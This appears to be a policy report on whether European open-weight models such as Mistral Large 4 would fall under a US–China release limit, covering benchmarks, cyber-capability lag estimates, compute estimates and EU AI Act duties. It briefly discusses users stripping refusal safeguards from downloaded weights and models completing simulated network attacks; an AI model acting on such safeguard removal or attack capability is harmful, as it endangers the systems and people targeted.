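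Mistral published all the open-model scores when it released the weights, and it chose which competitors to show. But other organisations designed the tests, and the Cyber Index and Terminal-Bench charts carry Artificial Analysis's name. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's November announcement of the model, and the figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026).

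Large 4 leads the other open models by 0.4 points on FrontierCode and one point on Terminal-Bench, so both results are safer to treat as ties. Mistral itself describes Large 4 as "effectively tied" with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index from Artificial Analysis, where Large 4 scores 48 percent. Its clearer advantage there is that it uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task.

Small differences in score also depend on the set-up. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands, and a better harness can raise the same model's score. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*, warns that Mistral's preview charts drew on results from different configurations. Mistral's scores on the coding index, which averages three tests, illustrate the problem. The preview scored 49.8 percent. Three weeks later the released model scored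 48 percent, even though it had gained 13 points on one of the tests, Terminal-Bench. Either it got worse at the other tests or Artificial Analysis measured the two versions differently.

Large 4 trails the closed models by much more than a difference in harness could explain. Fable 5.2 scores about two and a half times as high as Large 4 on FrontierCode. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to code from each of three Chinese open models, but 78 percent of the time they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4.

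### Cybersecurity

Hacking ability is the most likely reason for a release limit, so cyber results matter more than coding results. Mistral said in October that the preview ranked among the top five models in the world, open or closed, on the Cyber Index.

That ranking partly reflects which models refuse the tasks. One component, CyberGym-E2E, gives a model open-source software written in C or C++ and has it find, reproduce and patch a real memory bug. The preview scored 82 percent, the highest of any model at the time. Mistral acknowledges that several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task. Stanciuc reports that among the Chinese models, GLM-5.3 scored 29 percent on this component while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74 percent, an odd gap that refusals may also explain.

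A score lowered by refusals is a misleading basis for a release limit, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But as Maier points out, none of the refusal figures measures how easily someone could remove the refusal training.

The cyber scores also improved much less than the coding scores between preview and release. Mistral says three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback, produced major gains in both areas. But the Cyber Index score rose only from 50 to 51 percent, and the CyberGym-E2E score fell from 82 to 79. More training of this kind would not necessarily put Large 4 ahead of the leading Chinese models in hacking, even if it did in coding.

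### Overall ability

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which is the best independent measure of Large 4's general ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, in four groups of equal weight: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench are two of the nine, so the index partly repeats the coding results above.

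The released version of Mistral Large 4 scores 26, tenth of the 23 models in the comparison Maier cites. The preview scored 38 on an earlier version of the index. That placed it 64th of 225 models, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, also ranked above it.

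The Mistral Large 4 preview fell from 38 points to 25 overnight because Artificial Analysis changed its tests, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which summarises an article by ActuIA. In the new version, introduced on 27 October, 60 percent of the evaluations are private or have secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26.

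Developers of open models may have tuned them, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions were public, or the new tests may cover skills in which open models are weaker. Either way, a threshold based on public tests could make European models look closer to the frontier than they are. The change also weakens Mistral's claim that Large 4 significantly outperforms every American open-weight model, since the preview tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open on the new version.

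### The lag in months

The most detailed public estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. To measure the gap in time rather than points, AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It concluded that leading open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

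The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest are meant for people with some technical background but little security experience, while the hardest require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

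The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its methods to get the most out of them.

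AISI's estimate has another limit that matters for a deal, because GLM-5.2 matched closed models that came before a large improvement in hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2's short lag does not show that open models can match these newer models as quickly.

A joint test in July gave an early indication of how open models compare with the best American ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a collaboration between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another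 test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

If the lag of four to seven months still held, some open model should have matched the April models between August and November. Large 4 came out during that period, but AISI has not placed it on the scale. No title in AISI's list of posts in late November was about a European model, and CAISI does not seem to have published a test of one either.

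CAISI's broader tests suggest a longer lag for general ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five domains, and *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI found the gap was widening. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes disagree less than they appear to, because AISI described a narrowing gap in hacking, while CAISI described a widening gap mostly in other skills.

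These figures allow only a guess at Large 4's lag. In October its preview ranked below Moonshot's open model, probably Kimi K3, which had come out almost three months earlier. Adding three months to CAISI's six to eight gives a lag of nine to eleven months in general ability. The lag would be shorter in coding, where Large 4 easily beats Kimi K3. For hacking, the comparison gives only a minimum lag. If Large 4 matched Kimi K3 in AISI's tests, it would have been well below the best closed models of July, and so more than three months behind when Mistral released it.

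### Training compute

Outsiders can estimate Large 4's training compute from the hardware. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed that training achieves in practice, and by the training time. Mistral gives the number of chips, and Franzen reports that training lasted roughly two months, or about 5.2 million seconds:

3,800 chips × 2.25×10^15 operations per second × 0.35 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.6×10^25 FLOP

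The assumed chip speed is for arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. At 2.5×10^15 operations per second, the result would be 11 percent higher. The share of that speed achieved in training, 35 percent, is also an assumption. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the share varies between training runs. At 25 percent the total would be 1.1×10^25 operations, and at 50 percent 2.2×10^25.

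Longer training would raise the estimate in proportion. Lower precision could also raise it, because the chips process shorter numbers faster. The table assumes that they run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, still reaching 35 percent of their top speed at each precision. Real gains would be smaller, since some steps need higher precision.

| Training time | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
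|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.6×10^25 | 3.1×10^25 | 6.2×10^25 |
| 90 days | 2.3×10^25 | 4.7×10^25 | 9.3×10^25 |
| 120 days | 3.1×10^25 | 6.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 |

The reported two months may not include the three weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview. Those weeks would have added about 0.5×10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision if the whole cluster had been used for training. The actual amount was probably smaller because Mistral was serving the preview on the same infrastructure.

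One way to check these totals is to work out how much text each would require. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 2.9×10^11 operations per token for Large 4. At that rate, 1.6×10^25 FLOP would correspond to about 53 trillion tokens. If Mistral used only 30 trillion, this part of training took about 0.9×10^25 FLOP. The largest figure in the table would require more than 400 trillion tokens, which is implausible.

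The electricity supply also makes a much larger cluster unlikely. Mistral told Nolan that it trained the model on a 10-megawatt cluster in France. That is 2.6 kilowatts for each of 3,800 chips, which is enough to run a chip and its share of the cooling and networking, but not enough to run several times as many chips.

A reasonable range for Large 4's training compute is therefore 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP. That probably puts it above 10^25, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, though not by a wide margin. It almost certainly falls short of 10^26, the threshold reported for China's draft export rules. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days at 16-bit precision would take about 16,000 chips, a little over four times as many as in Mistral's cluster. Training at that scale depends more on money and access to Nvidia's chips than on expertise.

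### Three possible thresholds

China's draft rules set a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, and Large 4 has about half that. The draft's top-ten criterion is harder to apply, because Large 4 is outside the top ten for general ability but its preview was in the top five on the Cyber Index. Negotiators who adopted similar wording would have to decide which test to use and what to do about models that refuse to take it.

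European models would matter almost immediately if the United States and China set the threshold at the level of today's best open model. On coding, Mistral's Large 4 would already be covered, and the company's next release almost certainly would be too. On general ability or the Cyber Index, Large 4 would fall just short of the threshold, and one more generation might cross it.

The second possibility is a threshold at the level of today's best public closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Large 4 is clearly below that level, scoring 19.7 percent on FrontierCode against Fable 5.2's 49.1 percent. If Europe remains nine to eleven months behind in general ability, a European open model would match Fable 5.2 between August and October 2027. It could easily take longer, because the lag was measured while Chinese and American developers were still publishing models that others could learn from.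 Chinese developers would probably reach the threshold first, so the limit would start restricting them before Europe had a comparable model to publish.

The two governments could also set a higher threshold and restrict only models as strong as those that companies have built but not released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September. Outsiders have no scores for most of these models, so they can't tell how far behind Large 4 is, but the gap must be wider than its gap to the public models. The companies would have to share test results with both governments before anyone could define the threshold. A limit at this level would not restrict any current open-weight model, including the Chinese ones, and a European developer could keep publishing models for a year or more without breaching it.

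## Whether Europe would keep advancing if the two powers stopped publishing

The estimate that a European open model could match Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2027 assumes that Europeans can keep learning from what American and Chinese companies publish. A release limit would end some of that learning. European progress would probably slow rather than stop, and the slowdown would matter more the higher the two governments set the threshold.

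### What European developers take from abroad

The best-documented case of borrowing is Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. Raschka found in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that it has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from a year earlier, except that Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled the size of each. The two are almost the same size, with 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek V3 and 673 billion in the language part of Large 3.

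DeepSeek's design, like Large 4's, uses only a few experts per token. It also saves memory through multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek introduced this technique with an earlier model and published experiments comparing it with the alternatives, so other developers could skip those experiments. Moonshot also used the design, enlarging it to a trillion parameters for Kimi K2. Developers have borrowed from one another in several directions, since Mistral released a model built from experts in 2023, a year before DeepSeek V3.

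A company can copy a model's design without copying its weights. Raschka thinks Mistral probably trained Large 3 from scratch, because a model's weights are fitted to its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and Large 3 uses Mistral's own. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, meaning it didn't start from someone else's weights. It could still have borrowed the architecture or trained on text that other models wrote. Large 4 has as many specialised experts as Large 3, so it may be an enlarged version of the same design, though that alone doesn't prove it. Mistral promised details of the architecture and the later stages of training, but had not published a full technical report by the end of October, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

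Some smaller European projects start from foreign weights. The European Open Source AI Index lists the Finnish Poro 2 and the German LeoLM as built on Meta's Llama models, and the Dutch Fietje as built on Microsoft's Phi-2. It also lists European models built on their own base models, including the Swiss Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, and EuroLLM, with 22 billion. In a review of Mistral's Large 3 for the index, Liesenfeld (2025) criticises the company for withholding the model's training data and drawing attention away from projects like Apertus that share theirs. Those projects could supply other Europeans with data and methods if foreign developers stopped publishing.

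Mistral also uses foreign open models commercially. In August, Mistral (2026) announced that its platform would host Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also described itself as an enthusiastic contributor to a coalition around Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Nvidia publishes data and training code for Nemotron as well as weights.

### What a limit on weights would remove

Under a release limit, researchers could still publish papers, and companies could still release weaker models. But people can learn a good deal about a model's design from its weights. Mistral published no technical report with Large 3, yet Raschka worked out its architecture from the files on Hugging Face. Nobody could do that with a model whose files stayed private, so Europeans would learn only what its developer chose to publish.

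Models just below the limit would remain useful starting points. If the limit were 90 on the scale used earlier, a Chinese company could publish a model that scored 89, and a European developer could train it further until it passed 90. Reinforcement learning might be enough. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training, does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to figures from his post, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

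Starting from Chinese weights would work better for a single release than for a continuing series. Europe's first covered model could be built this way, but its successors would have to start from European weights, because the United States and China would no longer release models above the threshold.

Distillation would become harder too. A developer that has downloaded an open model can generate as much text from it as its chips allow, including the model's full reasoning. With a closed model, it must buy the outputs from a company that can refuse to sell them. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had found industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic responded by stopping users from editing conversation history, keeping older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and deploying a system to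 detect bulk extraction. It also cut quotas, closed tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful.

Anthropic says that with these measures in place, outsiders could extract 90 to 99 percent less reasoning text. If so, collecting the same amount would take 10 to 100 times as many requests. Distillers can target the models of less protected companies instead, so Anthropic has asked other American developers and cloud providers to adopt similar defences. As of mid-October, the US executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation, and David Sacks, an influential AI adviser, had suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less urgent.

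Congress is considering a narrower rule. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from a list of Chinese companies, or any substantially derived from those models by further training or distillation. If the bill passed, a European developer that built on DeepSeek's weights could lose the Pentagon as a customer.

### How long Europe would take to reach a fixed threshold

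Suppose the limit takes effect in December 2026, with a threshold at the level of the best closed models at that time. If Europe trails those models by N months and keeps advancing as fast as they did, it reaches the threshold after N months. If it advances at a fraction s of that pace, it takes N/s months.

| Capability lag | At full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months (June 2027) | 12 months (December 2027) |
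| 18 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 36 months (December 2029) |

Closed models could advance beyond the threshold during the wait. In the slowest case, Europe would publish a model in late 2029 that matched the best closed models of late 2026. It would be as useful to an attacker as if someone had released it in 2026, but defenders with access to closed models would have tools three years newer.

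Europe would not slow down immediately, because it could still use the papers and weights already published. If these kept Europe at full speed for six months and it then fell to half speed, a developer six months behind the two powers would not be delayed in matching the models they had when they stopped publishing. A developer 18 months behind would take 30 months instead of 18.

If the threshold rose at a fraction g of the frontier's pace, a developer starting N months behind it and advancing at a fraction s of the frontier's pace would reach it in N/(s − g) months. With a six-month lag and a threshold rising at half the frontier's pace, a full-speed developer would take 12 months to reach it, and a half-speed developer never would.

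If the threshold were set at the level of today's best open models, losing foreign inputs would hardly matter. If Europe were three months behind that level, it would still reach it in six months at half its current pace.

### Capacity in operation and capacity on paper

Europe could partly replace lost knowledge with more computing power, and it has recently been adding some. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. The 3,800 newer chips used for Large 4 have almost three times the combined top speed at 16-bit precision.

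Mistral aims to build up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times the 10-megawatt cluster that trained Large 4. In 2025, the European Commission announced a plan for up to five AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The table converts these plans into training compute using the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for Large 4.

| Capacity | Status | Approximate chips | Compute in a 90-day run |
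|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained Large 4 | In operation | 3,800 | 2.3×10^25 FLOP |
| One EU gigafactory | Planned | 100,000 | 6×10^26 FLOP |
| Mistral's full 1 gigawatt | Goal for 2030 | 380,000 | 2.3×10^27 FLOP |

The last two figures are upper limits, since neither project would devote all its chips to one model. Mistral is financing its expansion partly through "European Compute Units", which give companies access to its infrastructure in return for multi-year commitments, and those customers will need some of the capacity. If Mistral used a tenth of a gigawatt for one 90-day run, it would reach about 2.3×10^26 FLOP, still well above the 10^26 in China's draft export rules.

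None of this planned capacity helps a developer that wants to publish in 2027. It matters more for the slower cases in the first table, but only if Europe can still buy the chips.

### Algorithms against computing power

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to estimate how much each kind of input contributes. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. Models at the frontier had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then related capability C to training compute F:

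C = k ln F + b

Here k, estimated at 0.168, measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, out of a total advance of 0.55. A developer that adopted every new algorithm but added no compute would therefore advance at about 55 percent of the frontier's pace.

Relying on chips alone would be hard. By the same equation, compute would have to grow about 26-fold every year to match the frontier's pace without new algorithms, and about fivefold a year to match half that pace. Mistral's goal amounts to a hundredfold increase over four years, or about 3.2-fold a year, assuming that training keeps its present share and that chips do not improve.

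| New algorithms that reach Europe | Growth in training compute | Share of frontier pace | Wait from 6 months behind | Wait from 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 55% | 11 months | 33 months |
| None | 3.2 times a year | 35% | 17 months | 51 months |
| Half | 3.2 times a year | 62% | 10 months | 29 months |
| All | 3.2 times a year | 89% | 7 months | 20 months |

The third row seems the most plausible for Mistral under a release limit, because the company would still have its own researchers and everyone's published papers. At that speed, with a lag of nine to eleven months in general ability, Europe would match Fable 5.2 in the first half of 2028, several months later than at full speed. The estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues derived k from only three families of Llama models, and their range for the yearly gain from algorithms alone is 0.1 to 0.5 units.

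Algorithmic progress also divides the compute needed for a given capability by about six each year, on the central estimate. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7×10^25 a year from now, close to the earlier estimate for Large 4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of three times a year, which gives 3.3×10^25. Either way, a capability threshold takes less compute to reach each year, but only for developers that know the better algorithms.

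In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. This is partly encouraging for Europe, because Mistral could reach that total with a little over four times its present cluster. The strongest models may still need more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic's wording is consistent with a larger total for Fable, and supposed that Fable's first version might have taken 3×10^26 FLOP.

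The disclosure also suggests that much of Anthropic's lead comes from methods it keeps secret. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A release limit would reduce the supply of open Chinese models, from which Europeans can learn how others narrowed the gap, but it would not change Europe's access to Anthropic's secret methods, which Europe already lacks.

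Europe could try to discover the missing methods itself, but testing ideas also takes chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a developer with as much labour as a leading laboratory but a fifth of its research compute would find improvements at about half the leader's rate, or a fifth of the rate if it also had only a fifth of the labour. Published research reduces this disadvantage because developers don't have to rediscover what others have already described.

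Having fewer chips can add to Europe's disadvantage. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Mistral already trains above 10^25 FLOP, so it should benefit from many of them, but it can run fewer experiments at that size than a laboratory with more chips. A university consortium would find it harder still to tell which ideas work.

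AI is now speeding up research at leading laboratories. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads a November report by the nonprofit evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic is progressing at least twice as fast as it did at its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to extra research compute than METR does. European developers can use closed models for their own research as long as companies sell access, but they cannot use unreleased models.

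When the frontier speeds up, a lag in months also becomes a poor guide to how much progress a developer behind it still has to make. At 0.55 units a year, a six-month lag is about 0.28 units. If the frontier's pace had doubled before the limit took effect, the same lag would be 0.55 units, and a European developer still advancing at the old pace would need a year to reach the threshold, even if it lost no foreign inputs.

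## What the EU AI Act demands of a powerful open-weight release

Before publishing a covered model, a European company would have to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act does not ban open weights or require developers to get permission to publish. Stopping a dangerous release would depend largely on the Commission acting before the weights went online.

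The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, bind the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model and places it on the EU market. They apply wherever the provider is located, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer that moved to Paris would therefore have the same duties as when it offered models to Europeans from abroad.

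Releasing a model for free does not exempt it from the rules either. The European Commission explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a provider places a model on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Mistral fits this description because it sells access to the models it publishes. A public consortium with nothing to sell could argue that its release is not a commercial activity.

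The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The amendments did not change the open-source exemption in *Article 53*. The Commission marks amended passages in its online edition of the Act, and that article has no such marks.

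### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for open-source models, but the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

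To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises this gap because outsiders cannot reproduce a model without its training data. inno3 also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use.

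Mistral Large 4 would probably fail the exemption's licence test. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models disqualify licences that require separate permission for particular commercial uses. KIberblick explains that Mistral's modified version of the permissive MIT licence requires any business selling hosted access to AI models to get a separate agreement for commercial use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar problem, since companies that host models need an agreement once their corporate group's revenue reaches $20 million. Baker wants an EU body to check models that claim the exemption against published criteria.

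An open licence would make little difference to a covered model's obligations. The exemption for open models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a level that Large 4 probably passed. The exemption exists because authorities and other companies need less documentation from a developer when anyone can inspect its model. But inspection does not make a model less capable of helping with a cyberattack, so under the Act's preamble, openness alone is not enough to excuse a model that poses systemic risk from the rules.

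The table shows how the duties change. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) divides most of them the same way.

| Duty | Below systemic risk, qualifying open licence | Below systemic risk, other licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies using the model | No | Yes | Yes |
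| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

### Duties during training and after release

A developer should start dealing with the Commission before it has a model to publish. It must notify the Commission under Article 52 within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate their total training compute before a large training run starts. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission can reject the argument.

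The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This power will become more useful as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Without it, a developer with efficient methods could publish a covered model with only a copyright policy and a training summary.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering.

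The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules published by the European Commission, applies only to systemic-risk models. A company that signs has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. A company running a closed model can search its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs from other people's computers and relies on reports from users, researchers and journalists.

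The security commitment requires the developer to protect the weights from theft until it publishes them, even though it plans to release them. That makes sense if the developer needs time to test the model or might still decide not to publish.

The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download. Today the developer of a mid-range model can often use that exemption. Under a release limit, the first covered model from a European developer would be stronger than any new American or Chinese open model, so the developer would probably have to meet the commitment in full. Once someone had published a covered model, developers of weaker ones could use the exemption again.

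### The developer's decision to release

Signatories of the Code decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must set their criteria in advance. They have to consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do. They then test the model, allow a margin for error and compare the results with their criteria. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises it, the decision to develop, release or use a model depends on whether the company considers its systemic risks acceptable.

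If the risks are too high, the company has to reduce them or hold the model back. Its safeguards must suit how it plans to distribute the model and withstand attempts to defeat them, including by further training. A model that can complete a long attack on a company network could therefore be acceptable as a service, where the developer controls access, but not as a download, where users might remove its safeguards.

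A developer could still justify publication by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that removing its safeguards would be difficult, or that equally capable models are already available. A release limit would weaken the last argument because fewer such models would be available.

The Code also lists staged access as a way to reduce risk. A developer can withhold the weights at first, begin with vetted users, and widen access as it learns more. This gives it time to find and correct problems before it publishes the weights, when it can no longer correct them. The Code's requirements to monitor a model after release and update its safeguards are much more useful for a closed model than for an open one.

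Article 53(4) of the AI Act lets a provider rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only following harmonised technical standards gives it a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it complies with the law. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is wrong to say that companies also gain this presumption by following the Code. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. A European developer that refused to sign would still have all its duties under Article 55.

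### Mistral and the Code

Mistral has signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories also included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

As a signatory, Mistral must give the AI Office a safety framework, which contains its criteria, and a report on each systemic-risk model. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published either document for Large 4. The Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so this is not evidence of a breach. But without the documents, outsiders cannot tell what level of hacking ability Mistral would consider too dangerous to release, or how close Large 4 came to it.

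Mistral's disclosures suggest a staged release. Mistral says that after the preview and before it published the weights, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model with fewer restrictions. It did not name the authorities.

When it released the weights, Mistral also acknowledged that the model might help people attack others' systems. It said it would strengthen the safeguards over the coming months, but that will not change the copies attackers already have.

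The Russian site SecurityLab adds that Mistral monitored requests and saw the model refuse attempts to attack live targets. This is reassuring about the preview but not about modified copies. Mistral is also preparing a version for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Only vetted business partners will have access. The company evidently sees a reason to control who uses a less restricted version, though skilled users could try to make one from the public weights.

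*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to predict what the companies would do. A company that adopted the best existing practice in every area would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. The scores measure the documents against an ideal of risk management, not how dangerous a company's models are. A low score means that the Commission could have trouble proving that a company broke its own rules.

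### What the Commission can order

The Commission, rather than national regulators, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine providers. Under Article 93, it can also require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these powers work. To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to its weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking for any ties to the provider in the previous year.

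The regulation also lets the Commission issue an emergency order to stop a provider from making a model available, even before formal proceedings begin. The matter must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider must appear at first sight to have broken the Act. This power is the clearest legal basis for stopping a release.

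A provider could challenge an emergency order in court. The regulation rests on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, so the provider could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create a power to keep a model off the market. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the emergency order only lets it do so in time. No court seems to have considered the question.

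The ordinary procedure is too slow to stop an open-weight release. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 23 days after the preview, so waiting for an answer could have taken almost all of that time. The Commission would have had to investigate beforehand, issue an emergency order, or persuade Mistral to wait.

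Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A fine might deter a company that hopes to release more models, but it would matter much less to one that expected a single release to attract large investments or customers.

### Orders after publication

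Once the weights are public, the EU can still order the provider to delete the official files, stop selling access and withhold updates. European companies would probably stop using the model, if only to avoid legal trouble. The model would also be harder for most people to get. The order would not remove copies from private computers, and someone outside the EU could put the model back online within minutes.

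Mistral's licence lets anyone pass on Large 4 as long as they include the licence notice. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, not on people who only host or share copies. An order addressed to Mistral would not bind Hugging Face, though the Commission could ask the company to remove a model, and it might agree.

People who modify a model are also largely outside these rules. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that someone who substantially changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removed them and shared the result would not normally take on a provider's duties under this test. Other laws could still punish someone who used the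 modified model to commit a crime.

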